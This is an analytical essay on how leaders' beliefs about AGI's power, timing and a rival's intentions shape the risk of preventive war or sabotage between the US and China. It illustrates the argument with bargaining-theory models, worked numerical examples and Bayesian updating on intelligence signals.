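# Leaders' Beliefs about AGI in Estimates of War Risk

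## Why preventive war depends on what leaders expect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The United States and China lead the effort to build it, and a small literature in international relations examines whether the race between them could start a war. It could do so through preventive attack, in which a government expects AGI to make its rival far stronger and strikes while it still has a good chance of success.

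A preventive attack over AGI would depend on what a small number of people in Washington or Beijing think a future system will do, who they think will control it, and how soon they think it will arrive. Engineers can test an existing AI system, but these leaders would have to decide before anyone could check their beliefs about a future one. An estimate of war risk based only on the true state of the technology would therefore be incomplete, even if it described the technology perfectly, because it would leave out what these leaders believe.

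### AGI, decisive advantage and preventive attack

Writers define AGI differently, and the differences sometimes matter. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines it broadly, as human-level performance across many tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, wrote a chapter on averting attacks for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His definition also requires that AGI be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own, because this ability leads enthusiasts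 to expect explosive growth and transformed armies soon afterwards.

So two governments could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it has already arrived. Whether leaders call a system AGI probably matters less for the risk of war than what they expect to happen next. Mueller's definition already includes much of the coming surge in power, but under the broader definition a country could reach AGI with little change in the military balance.

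A decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that its holder could impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define it slightly more strictly, requiring that the holder get the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and be able to keep that position indefinitely. A leader can fear a decisive advantage without proof that one is possible. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could deliver one, and the political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence.

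In a preventive attack, a state uses force, sabotage or a cyberattack now because it expects a rival to be stronger or more dangerous later. In a preemptive attack, it strikes because it thinks the other side is about to strike. People, including governments, often confuse the two. Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), separates them by motive. Leaders who preempt feel forced into a war they do not want, while leaders who act preventively want a war soon because they think that waiting means a worse war or a worse peace. One of his examples of a preventive response is Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was aimed at a capability that Iraq did not yet have.

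Levy uses the term preventive war only for military responses to a shift in military power, and treats covert action as an alternative to it. Mueller includes much more, from missile strikes on data centres to cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. The wider definition suits AI better, since much of what a government might do to a rival's laboratories would not look like war. Estimates of the risk of preventive attack in this wider sense should also be higher than estimates of the risk of preventive war. Burdette and Demelash, for instance, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but that does not establish how likely sabotage is.

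### Why governments fight when they could bargain

Expecting to decline does not by itself explain why a government would fight. Every side loses something in a war, so there should be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war and illustrates it with two players who have to divide $100. Either player can fight instead of bargaining. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting. Such splits exist because a fight would cost the two players $40 in total.

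The same reasoning works for states. Let p be the chance that state A defeats state B, and let a and b be the two states' costs of war, as shares of the prize. A will refuse any share below p − a, and B will let A have any share up to p + b. The bargaining range lies between these two figures, and it exists as long as war costs something. To reach this result, Fearon has to assume that the prize can be divided, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that there is one true probability of victory, which both sides know exists even if they estimate it differently.

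Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rivals fight instead of making a deal. One is that they lack reliable information about each other's strength. In the money example, if each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Talking may do little to help, because each player has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

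The other answer is the commitment problem, which is the one that explains preventive war. A rising state would like to promise not to use its future strength to extract concessions from the declining one. The declining state would like to accept, and both would prefer that to a war. But no higher authority can enforce the promise, and once the rising state is strong it will have an incentive to renegotiate the terms. Both governments know in advance that the promise would be worthless, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, so the declining state may attack while it is still stronger.

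In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraqi troops in the United States, even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia. The worry was that Iraq would control enough oil to dictate terms. Neither government has to be confused or malevolent. They understand each other's motives and agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later. This agreement is part of the problem, because a declining state that did not expect its rival to rise would have no reason to hurry.

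In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power must be for bargaining to fail. A rising state can hand over everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise a future share so large that it would keep less than it could then win by fighting. If everything it has today plus the most it can credibly promise for later is worth less to the declining state than a war today, no offer will be enough. This happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received what it could secure by force. A slow decline leaves time to compensate the declining state at every step, but a large and rapid one does not.

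Powell also expresses the condition in terms of d, the fraction of everything at stake that war destroys. If both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning will jump by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the value, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, the jump would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

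AGI alarms people who think about war in this way because one country could pull far ahead in a short time. This could happen if AI systems begin to build better AI systems, as Rendall and colleagues describe. Whether it will happen is uncertain, but a leader who expects it expects the kind of shift in power that makes bargains fail.

### A two-period example

A small calculation shows where the expectation enters. There are two periods, today and tomorrow, with a prize worth 1 in each. State A is strong today. Its rival, state B, may have AGI by tomorrow. A war today settles who gets both prizes. A would win it with probability 0.8 and would pay a cost of 0.2, so for A a war today is worth

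2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4.

Now take peace. The most that B can offer today is the whole of today's prize, which is 1. Tomorrow B is stronger and sets the terms, and it will leave A only what A could get by fighting at that point: A's later chance of winning, minus the cost of 0.2. Call that later chance q. Peace is then worth at most

1 + (q − 0.2) = 0.8 + q.

A prefers war when 1.4 is greater than 0.8 + q, which means when q is below 0.6.

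| A's expected chance of winning tomorrow (q) | The most A expects from peace | War today | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | War |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | War |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | War |

A has to choose today, when q is only what A's leaders expect their chance to be tomorrow. The condition does not include the chance A would actually have. Even an analyst with perfect knowledge of B's laboratories would predict A's choice wrongly if they used what B's AI will do instead of what A's leaders think it will do.

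State A can be the country that is ahead in AI. Burdette and Demelash find preventive war relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from getting one. If A is defending a monopoly, its 0.8 reflects the lead that AGI already gives it, and q is how its leaders expect to fare once B has caught up.

The threshold of 0.6 assumes that B will take everything it can in tomorrow's bargaining. Fearon's model makes the same assumption, since the state that has risen demands just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving in and fighting. Powell instead considers the most that B could credibly leave A, which is everything except B's own value for war. If war also costs B 0.2, A would get q + 0.2, compared with q − 0.2 under the harsher assumption. A would then fight only if it expected its chance of winning to fall below 0.2, so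 the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.2 without any change in what anyone believes about AGI. The harsher assumption seems to be a better fit for a rival with a decisive advantage, who would have little need to be generous.

In this example, a moderate increase in the cost of war does not change A's decision, but a large enough increase ensures peace. If the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the value of war today falls to 1.2. A's fallback tomorrow also gets worse, because the higher cost would apply then too, so the threshold stays at 0.6. A larger increase has a different effect because A's share of tomorrow's prize cannot fall below zero. B can offer A all of today's prize, so the best available peace is worth at least 1, however weak A expects to become. War today is worth 1.6 minus its cost. Once the cost reaches 0.6, war is worth at most 1, and A keeps the peace even if its leaders expect to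 be helpless tomorrow.

That ceiling may rule out preventive war between two nuclear powers, but the cost in these models is a ratio. Fearon defines it relative to what the leaders stand to gain or lose, so the cost falls when a leader places more value on the prize, even if the war would destroy just as many cities. Belief in AGI can raise that value. Patell and Guest argue that a government that thinks its survival is at stake could regard the risk of nuclear escalation as worth taking, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. What leaders expect from AGI can therefore make preventive war more attractive in two ways, by lowering their estimate of their chances later and by lowering the cost of war now relative to the stakes.

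Mueller notes that some smaller attacks on AI targets would cost the attacker very little, so the ceiling would not prevent them. But sabotaging a data centre does not settle both periods as the war in the example does, and a government planning an attack on an AI programme must also consider whether it would work and what retaliation might follow.

### False beliefs and unforeseen power

A false belief in AGI's power can cause a preventive war. Suppose that B's AGI will disappoint and that A's true chance of winning a war tomorrow is 0.75, but A's leaders believe AGI enthusiasts and expect 0.5. They attack because they value war at 1.4 and peace at 1.3 at most. The peace they turned down was really worth up to 1.55. If war costs B 0.2, B gets 0.2 from fighting, when even the peace most generous to A would have left B with 0.45. Together the two states lose 0.4, the combined cost of the war.

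B's leaders may have known all along that their AGI was weak. Saying so would not have helped much, since they would have said the same thing if it had been powerful. In this case, the information problem makes the commitment problem worse.

Most recent writers on the subject accept some version of this point, including those who doubt that AGI will be decisive. Patell and Guest say that a decisive shift in power may not be technically possible, but that the risk of preventive action against the United States may still rise if adversaries perceive American AI as a severe enough threat. Mueller goes further, writing that for deterrence and stability, the rate of progress towards AGI and the effects of reaching it "matter less than decisionmakers' beliefs and expectations about those matters". He does not present this as a measured result. It follows from the structure of the decision, as in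 the two-period example. Over a longer period the true rate of progress presumably matters a good deal, but it affects the decision to attack only by shaping leaders' beliefs, through the news and intelligence reports.

A real shift in power cannot cause a preventive war if nobody foresees it. In the reverse of the previous example, B's AGI will be overwhelming and A's true chance of winning a war tomorrow is 0.1, but A's leaders expect no change and put it at 0.8. They think peace could be worth as much as 1.6, so they do not attack. Tomorrow B dictates the terms and A gets nothing. A ends up with 1 at most, when a war would have brought it 1.4. B might then use its new power aggressively, which could lead to war, but not a preventive one.

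Rendall and colleagues think that something like this blindness may be helping to prevent war at the moment. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is still only theoretical, and policymakers who have no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The same complacency leads governments to underestimate other dangers from AI, so it should not be encouraged. The protection may also be fragile, because leaders have to stay blind for as long as an attack could still work. Rendall and colleagues expect the temptation to attack to be strongest if it becomes evident that a rival's systems are rapidly improving themselves. A's estimate of q could then fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in a few weeks of briefings, even though B had not become any stronger in that time.

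In the historical cases that Levy collects, the motive for war was a forecast. German military leaders in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to win a two-front war against Russia and France. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because of what Russia would be able to do once the Trans-Siberian railway was complete. Levy also suggests that leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will eventually rise use the speed of its rise to judge whether it will overtake them and how large its final lead will be. If that is right, a run of rapid advances in AI could frighten a government far out of proportion to what those advances had actually changed.

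Many governments have foreseen their own decline without using force to prevent it. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let first the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons. Yet Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wondered whether the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might one day force the United States to start a war at a time of its own choosing. Eisenhower apparently thought that deterrence would work but worried about paying for it indefinitely, so his concern also rested on a forecast, in this case of cost rather than defeat.

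How long leaders expect the bad period to last matters too. Levy attributes Britain's appeasement of Germany in the 1930s largely to a belief that the German lead would be temporary. The two-period example can't capture this because it ends before A could recover. If a third period is added in which A recovers, the case for fighting today gets weaker, because war would risk a prize that A could expect to benefit from later. Something similar could hold for AGI. Patell and Guest suggest that America's adversaries might expect to catch up eventually, in which case they would need reassurance only until then.

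## Believing that AGI would give a decisive advantage

A government has to judge how much power a rival would gain from AGI, how quickly, how long the rival's lead would last, and whether the rival would use that power against it. A leader can be sure of one of these and doubt another. For example, a leader might expect AGI to transform warfare but think that every major power will have it within a year.

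### Four powers attributed to AGI

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI have said it could give a state:

- irresistible offence, meaning military and cyber power against which other states cannot protect themselves
- invulnerable defence, especially against a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth that shifts the distribution of power between states
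- control of information, with tools that could manipulate and reprogramme a rival's political system.

Jim Mitre, also of RAND, gave the US Senate an example of irresistible offence in written testimony in March 2025. He described a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not launch one in return (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

These capabilities would frighten a rival in different ways. A cyberattack could come without warning, but turning a booming economy into weapons takes years, and rivals can watch it happen. An invulnerable defence harms nobody directly, but it would let a state use its other advantages without fear of retaliation.

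Mueller is reporting what others expect, and some of them are very confident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney is more cautious in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*. He thinks it more than 50% likely that a country that develops superintelligence alone would go on to gain a decisive advantage. Developing it alone matters because, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reaching superintelligence a week early would not automatically bring supremacy. The advantage depends on the gap in capabilities, and a China that stayed nearly level with the United States would probably remain a great power.

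Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But the question was about technology, so a leader could agree with them and still doubt that faster progress would let one state dominate the others.

### Size, duration, intention and speed

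A small calculation shows why it matters which of these beliefs a leader holds. Suppose a government enjoys benefits worth 1 a year and fears that a rival with AGI could take part of them. Attacking would certainly stop the rival, but the government would lose 2 by doing so. Its expected loss from waiting is the yearly loss multiplied by the number of years the rival's lead lasts and by the chance that the rival uses that lead.

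| Yearly loss | Years the lead lasts | Chance the rival uses it | Expected loss from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 90% | 3.15 | Attack |
| 0.3 | 5 | 90% | 1.35 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 2 | 90% | 1.26 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 5 | 50% | 1.75 | Wait |

The government in the top row attacks. Each of the other rows changes one belief, which is enough to make the government wait.

The table omits speed because speed affects whether the two sides can make a deal. If war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, a gain of 40 percentage points in one period is too large for a deal under Powell's condition, but the same gain in four steps of 10 points is not.

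It matters a lot how quickly leaders think AGI would spread through an army and an economy. Mueller assumes this would take more than a few years. Fearon, in the same volume, also expects delays, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

Leaders who expect a rival's lead in AGI to be short may see an attack as pointless or even counterproductive. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a fast follower, letting American companies reach AGI first and then putting the technology to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories, and destroying them would deprive it of the research it hoped to copy.

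### When leaders would be most tempted to attack

Burdette and Demelash turn beliefs like these into a framework with four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*. Two describe the future leaders expect: the characteristics of the shift in power and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war. The other two are how well the available methods of attack would work and how much they would cost.

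Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last.

Clark puts too much weight on one belief in concluding that the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology is immensely powerful. A convinced leader still has no reason to attack if no available method would work, or if the rival seems harmless. In the passage that Clark quotes, leaders gamble on war only if they think that the shift in power would be irrevocable and would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They must also think that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

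Several beliefs have to coincide for the danger to arise, so a government can reduce it without changing anyone's mind about AGI. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. A rival might then fear American AGI as much as before but see less chance of stopping it. This advice applies only if developing AGI requires very large computing facilities.

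Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely overall, but more likely as a way to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The two-period example suggests one reason for this difference. If war reduces a state's payoff by 0.2, a state that fears a rival's future monopoly but is evenly matched with the rival today gets 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 from fighting now. The rival can offer it all of today's prize, which is worth 1, so it keeps the peace even if it expects to be helpless tomorrow. A state that already has AGI and a 90% chance of winning, but expects its rival to catch up and reduce that chance to 50%, gets 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 from war now and at most 1 + (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.3 from peace. It therefore attacks, although it faces a smaller decline than the first state and would only fall to equality. A state that fears decline also needs a good chance of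 winning now to have reason to attack, and the holder of the monopoly is more likely to have that chance.

The holder would also have fewer doubts about what its rival is about to gain, because it has seen what its own AGI can do. If its AGI has disappointed, though, it would lose that reason to attack.

The May 2025 working paper and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reach the same conclusions, but their abstracts describe the subject differently. The working paper's abstract refers to "preventive war" throughout. The later abstract refers to pressures for preventive military action and describes preventive attacks as more likely when a state wants to keep a monopoly, but its low absolute probability still applies to war. The comparison between the two motives therefore covers a wider range of actions than the low estimate does.

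This distinction partly explains why Burdette and Demelash disagree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Patell and Guest place the two works at opposite extremes on how likely preventive conflict is. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a deterrence system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A reader could accept that sabotage is likely and war is not, but it remains disputed whether sabotage would stay limited.

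### Three doubts that a rival may have

Patell and Guest consider the perspective of a government watching the United States. The worst outcome such a government fears is that the United States would use a decisive advantage to undermine the survival of the government's own country, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They say the government might not be certain whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, or whether the United States would want to use it to trample others.

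A government can think each of the three points very likely and still have good reason not to attack, because the fear is justified only if all three are true, so their probabilities multiply. In the earlier example, a loss of 0.7 a year for five years comes to 3.5. A government that is 90% sure of each point, given the ones before it, puts the chance of being trampled at 73%. Its expected loss from waiting is 2.6, which is more than the loss of 2 from attacking, so it attacks. If it is only 80% sure of each point, the chance falls to 51% and the expected loss to 1.8, so it waits.

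The same arithmetic supports their case for what they call restraint, a strategy in which the United States shows that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to. If the government that is 90% sure of everything became only 70% sure that the United States would use its advantage, its expected loss would fall just below 2, so it would wait without having to trust the United States. A government that is certain that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will get one needs more persuading, because it would wait only if it put the chance of the United States using that advantage below 57%.

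Patell and Guest argue that restraint would be in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

Such a promise is hard to make believable. States often show good intentions by making a sacrifice up front that a state with bad intentions would refuse to make. Patell and Guest explain why this fails here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained United States. An aggressive one would gain the same 10, plus perhaps 50 from dominating its rivals later. It would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would make, so rivals couldn't use the sacrifice to tell which one they faced.

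A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle, but it would have to exceed the 50 that an aggressive government hopes to gain. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a country with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think it more promising to put American assets in escrow, which the United States would forfeit if it broke the promise. Governments have little experience with such arrangements, and the sums would have to be enormous.

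The United States could also try to make trampling impossible by building AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities or refuse to use them. Developers do not yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the systems they know about have these limits and that no secret systems lack them.

Even a government that is sincere today may not stay so. Leaders change, and a rival may suspect that any leader would become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. This suspicion also complicates the multiplication above, because a breakthrough could remove the doubts together, by convincing a government that a decisive advantage was possible and making it more afraid of how the United States would use one.

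For these reasons Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough. They suggest combining several, including continuing diplomacy, which would at least give rivals new evidence about American intentions. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours mutual restraint and assurance over a system in which great powers threaten to attack each other's AI projects.

According to RAND's summary of *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Mueller, 2025), uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks to counter a danger when they don't know how large or how near it is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a leader expects to learn more before it is too late to act.

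### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon's chapter for Kreps and colleagues gives leaders a reason to doubt that AGI could provide a decisive advantage. It begins by observing that before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, whereas a nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle. North Korea has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion.

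Wealth and conventional strength therefore no longer bring the power to conquer. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding after it has lost on the battlefield, so the outcome depends at least as much on resolve as on strength. Even if AGI made one country immensely rich, that country still could not safely invade a nuclear rival or easily coerce it over the rival's vital interests.

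To change this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys the rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions.

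If the attacker in such a strike has to destroy 200 weapons and has an independent 99% chance with each, it has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one weapon survives. The attacker would also need a realistic test to know whether its chance with each weapon was 99.9% or 99%.

Fearon argues that the effects of a cyberattack on the rival's command systems would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also disconnect its systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

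He thinks perfect defence would be even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with decoys, and a state that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory or send them underwater to the enemy's ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon's last premise is that the threatened state would respond. Even without AGI, it could build decoys, hide weapons or choose an attack route by tossing a coin, and no AI could predict the toss from the information available to it. He admits that these countermeasures could bring new dangers. But if the countermeasures work, reaching AGI first would not produce the sudden leap in military power that could justify an attack.

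The argument is strongest against claims about invasion and disarming strikes. It is weaker where a defender would have little time to respond, and Fearon accepts that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly help conventional operations in the short run. He also has no answer to the possibility of an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, which he regards as fanciful but which is close to an extreme form of the fourth capability on Mueller's list.

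Survival may also not be enough for the leaders of a great power. North Korea is safe from invasion but has little influence over world politics. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as nearly disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if China stops being a great power. Fearon's argument gives Chinese leaders some reassurance that the Party would survive, but much less that China would remain a great power. A government that expected to keep its territory but lose its influence could still see AGI as a disaster, though perhaps not one worth fighting a nuclear war to prevent.

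### If leaders are not persuaded

Even if Fearon is right, his argument will not reduce leaders' fear unless they believe it. A leader who still thinks AGI will make the country's arsenal useless would attack in the two-period example, where war costs only 0.2. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

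The best reply is that nuclear weapons restrain these leaders too. A leader who expects AGI to defeat nuclear arsenals in the future still faces a rival whose arsenal works now, so preventive war would risk nuclear retaliation to avoid a danger that may never come. The frightened leader in the example would keep the peace if the cost of war were realistic for a nuclear war instead of 0.2. Fearon similarly guesses that a leader who believes a nuclear first strike has become more promising would still be unlikely to launch a premeditated one, because nobody could be confident of success and few political gains would be worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues also think that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, but such an attack would be preemptive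 rather than preventive.

This reply seems convincing for a state without AGI, but less so for one that has AGI and believes its new defences will work. In the earlier example, the state with a monopoly has a 90% chance of winning now and 50% later. If it expects war with a nuclear rival to cost 1, war is worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 it can get from peace today. If it believes that its AGI defences would halve that cost, war is worth 1.3 and it attacks. Leaders with a monopoly could therefore attack because they overestimate their own AGI, as well as because they fear their rival's.

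Nuclear weapons also do little to prevent small attacks. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited or too ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response, although nobody can be sure in advance where the limit lies. He adds that when an attack has little downside, a government has little reason to hold back, even if the attack will probably fail. Suppose an act of sabotage has a 20% chance of preventing the loss of 3.5 and causes the attacker an expected loss of only 0.05, including losses from retaliation. Any government that puts the chance of being trampled above about 7% would then find the sabotage worth trying. A government that gave each of Patell and Guest's three points only a 45% chance would put the chance of being trampled at 9%, so it would still sabotage its rival's data centres even though it would be far too doubtful to start a war over AGI.

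## Judging how close a rival is to AGI

A government that fears a rival having AGI also has to judge how close the rival is to building it. The government can negotiate, try to catch up or wait if AGI seems decades away, but if it seems months away, the government may have to attack soon or lose the chance.

### What outsiders can observe

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they have nothing similar to count for AI. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that the progress that matters lies in datasets, private code and privately owned computers, which outsiders cannot easily examine. Developers can also copy code, hide it or show only part of it. Even someone with full access to a system may struggle to judge how capable it is. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often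 wrong, and they expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

A government can test the models that a rival's companies release, but a laboratory may be keeping its best model secret. Brundage, in the same volume as Kreps, recalls that companies sometimes held models back for many months. By 2025 they typically allowed a few days to a few weeks for outside testing before a release. While the delay is short, public models are a fairly good guide to secret ones. But a laboratory that was using its best model to build a better one would have a strong reason to keep it secret for longer, so public models could become a poor guide when governments most need to know how close a rival is.

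Computing hardware is easier to watch. Large clusters of chips need a lot of construction and electricity, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Brundage thinks governments can already make informed estimates of how much computing power their rivals have. But he argues that even exact knowledge would not be enough, because a country may operate a data centre on another country's territory, the same chips can do many different jobs, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

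Analysts can count a rival's chips correctly and still be far off about how much effective computing power it is using to train its next model. Suppose they correctly count 100,000 chips at a rival laboratory. If it uses a fifth of them for training, it has 20,000 chips at work. If it uses four fifths, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, it has the equivalent of 240,000, or twelve times as many.

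Spying can fill some of the gaps. According to Brundage, experts at RAND found that the leading companies were years away from reliably protecting themselves against sophisticated state attackers, and hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. A determined government may therefore know much more about a rival's models than the public does, but it still has to work out what a stolen document or an intercepted message implies about when AGI will arrive.

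### How warning signs change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief given new evidence. Suppose a government's analysts think there is a 10% chance that a rival is within a year of AGI. They then notice a warning sign, which is that the rival's best researchers have suddenly stopped publishing. They think this sign would appear 80% of the time if the rival were within a year of AGI, and 20% of the time if it were not.

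Out of 1,000 rivals in this position, 100 would be less than a year from AGI, and 80 of those would show the sign. Of the other 900, 180 would show it too. So 80 of the 260 rivals that show the sign are close to AGI, and the analysts should raise their estimate that the rival is less than a year from AGI from 10% to 31%. If a second, independent sign is equally informative, 64 of the 80 and 36 of the 180 will also show that one. Of the 100 rivals that show both signs, 64 are close to AGI, so the estimate should rise to 64%.

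| Evidence | Belief that the rival is within a year of AGI |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| One sign | 31% |
| Two independent signs | 64% |
| Two signs from the same source | 31% |
| Two signs, with an even chance that the second merely repeats the first | 40% |
| A search for the sign that finds nothing | 3% |

If both signs come from the same source, the second adds nothing. Two agencies might each report that a rival is close to AGI because both have spoken to the same defector. A leader who treats their reports as independent will put the probability that the rival is close at 64%, when the evidence supports only 31%. Analysts may not know whether their sources overlap. If they think there is an even chance that the second report just repeats the first, the probability should be 40%.

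Governments that see the same signs and reason correctly can still disagree about how close a rival is to AGI, because they started with different beliefs. For example, after seeing the same two independent signs, a government that began with a 2% estimate of the chance that the rival is close should raise it to 25%, while one that began at 30% should raise it to 87%.

The 80% and 20% in the example are also guesses, because no country has a record of past approaches to AGI that shows how often researchers stop publishing beforehand or for some other reason. If the sign appeared 40% of the time when AGI was not close, rather than 20%, two independent signs would raise the belief only to 31%, the same as one sign in the original example.

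### Arming in secret

A rival chooses what to build and how much of it to hide, and the calculation doesn't account for this. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly through nuclear programmes. In their work on AGI, Burdette and Demelash cite two of the main models, including the one in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014).

Their model has two countries, a target and a deterrer. The target secretly decides whether to pay for new military power, which arrives after a delay. The deterrer has some chance of detecting that the target is arming, and it never gets a false alarm. It then either offers a deal or attacks before the new power arrives. A response on the political science blog Duck of Minerva describes the delay as the model's key innovation, because it gives the deterrer time to attack.

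The deterrer attacks when the chance that the target is arming, multiplied by what the deterrer would lose from the shift in power, is greater than what war would destroy. If the deterrer would lose 0.4 from the shift and war would destroy 0.2, it attacks when it thinks the chance of arming is above 50%.

Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when the deterrer can always see what the target is doing. The target does not arm, because it knows it would be attacked before it gained any new power. Detection does not have to be perfect. If arming lowers the target's payoff by 0.1 and going undetected would raise it by 0.4, a 75% chance of detection is enough, because the expected gain is then only 0.1.

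With a 50% chance of detection, peace breaks down. If the target never armed, the deterrer would have no reason to attack when it found nothing, so the target would gain by arming in secret. But arming would be pointless if the target always did it, because the deterrer would always attack. Neither side can therefore act predictably. In this example, the target arms two thirds of the time, and the deterrer attacks half the time even when it has found nothing. War breaks out two thirds of the time, and a quarter of these wars are against a target that was not arming.

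Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 70% lowers the chance of war only from 67% to 62%, although the share of wars that are mistaken falls from 25% to 6%. Raising the chance of detection from 70% to 75% brings peace. Spending on intelligence could therefore seem to achieve little for years before making a large difference.

The model also results in peace if war would harm the deterrer more than the shift in power would, as a full-scale war between nuclear powers might. The target can then arm openly without being stopped.

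In a longer version of the model, an attack only delays the target. If the deterrer values next year at 90% of this year, an attack that keeps the target weak for two years is worthwhile only if the deterrer's yearly loss from the target's new strength would exceed 58% of the cost of war. For a ten-year delay, the figure is 17%. This matters for AI because a bombed laboratory might lose its chips but keep its algorithms and staff, and so recover quickly.

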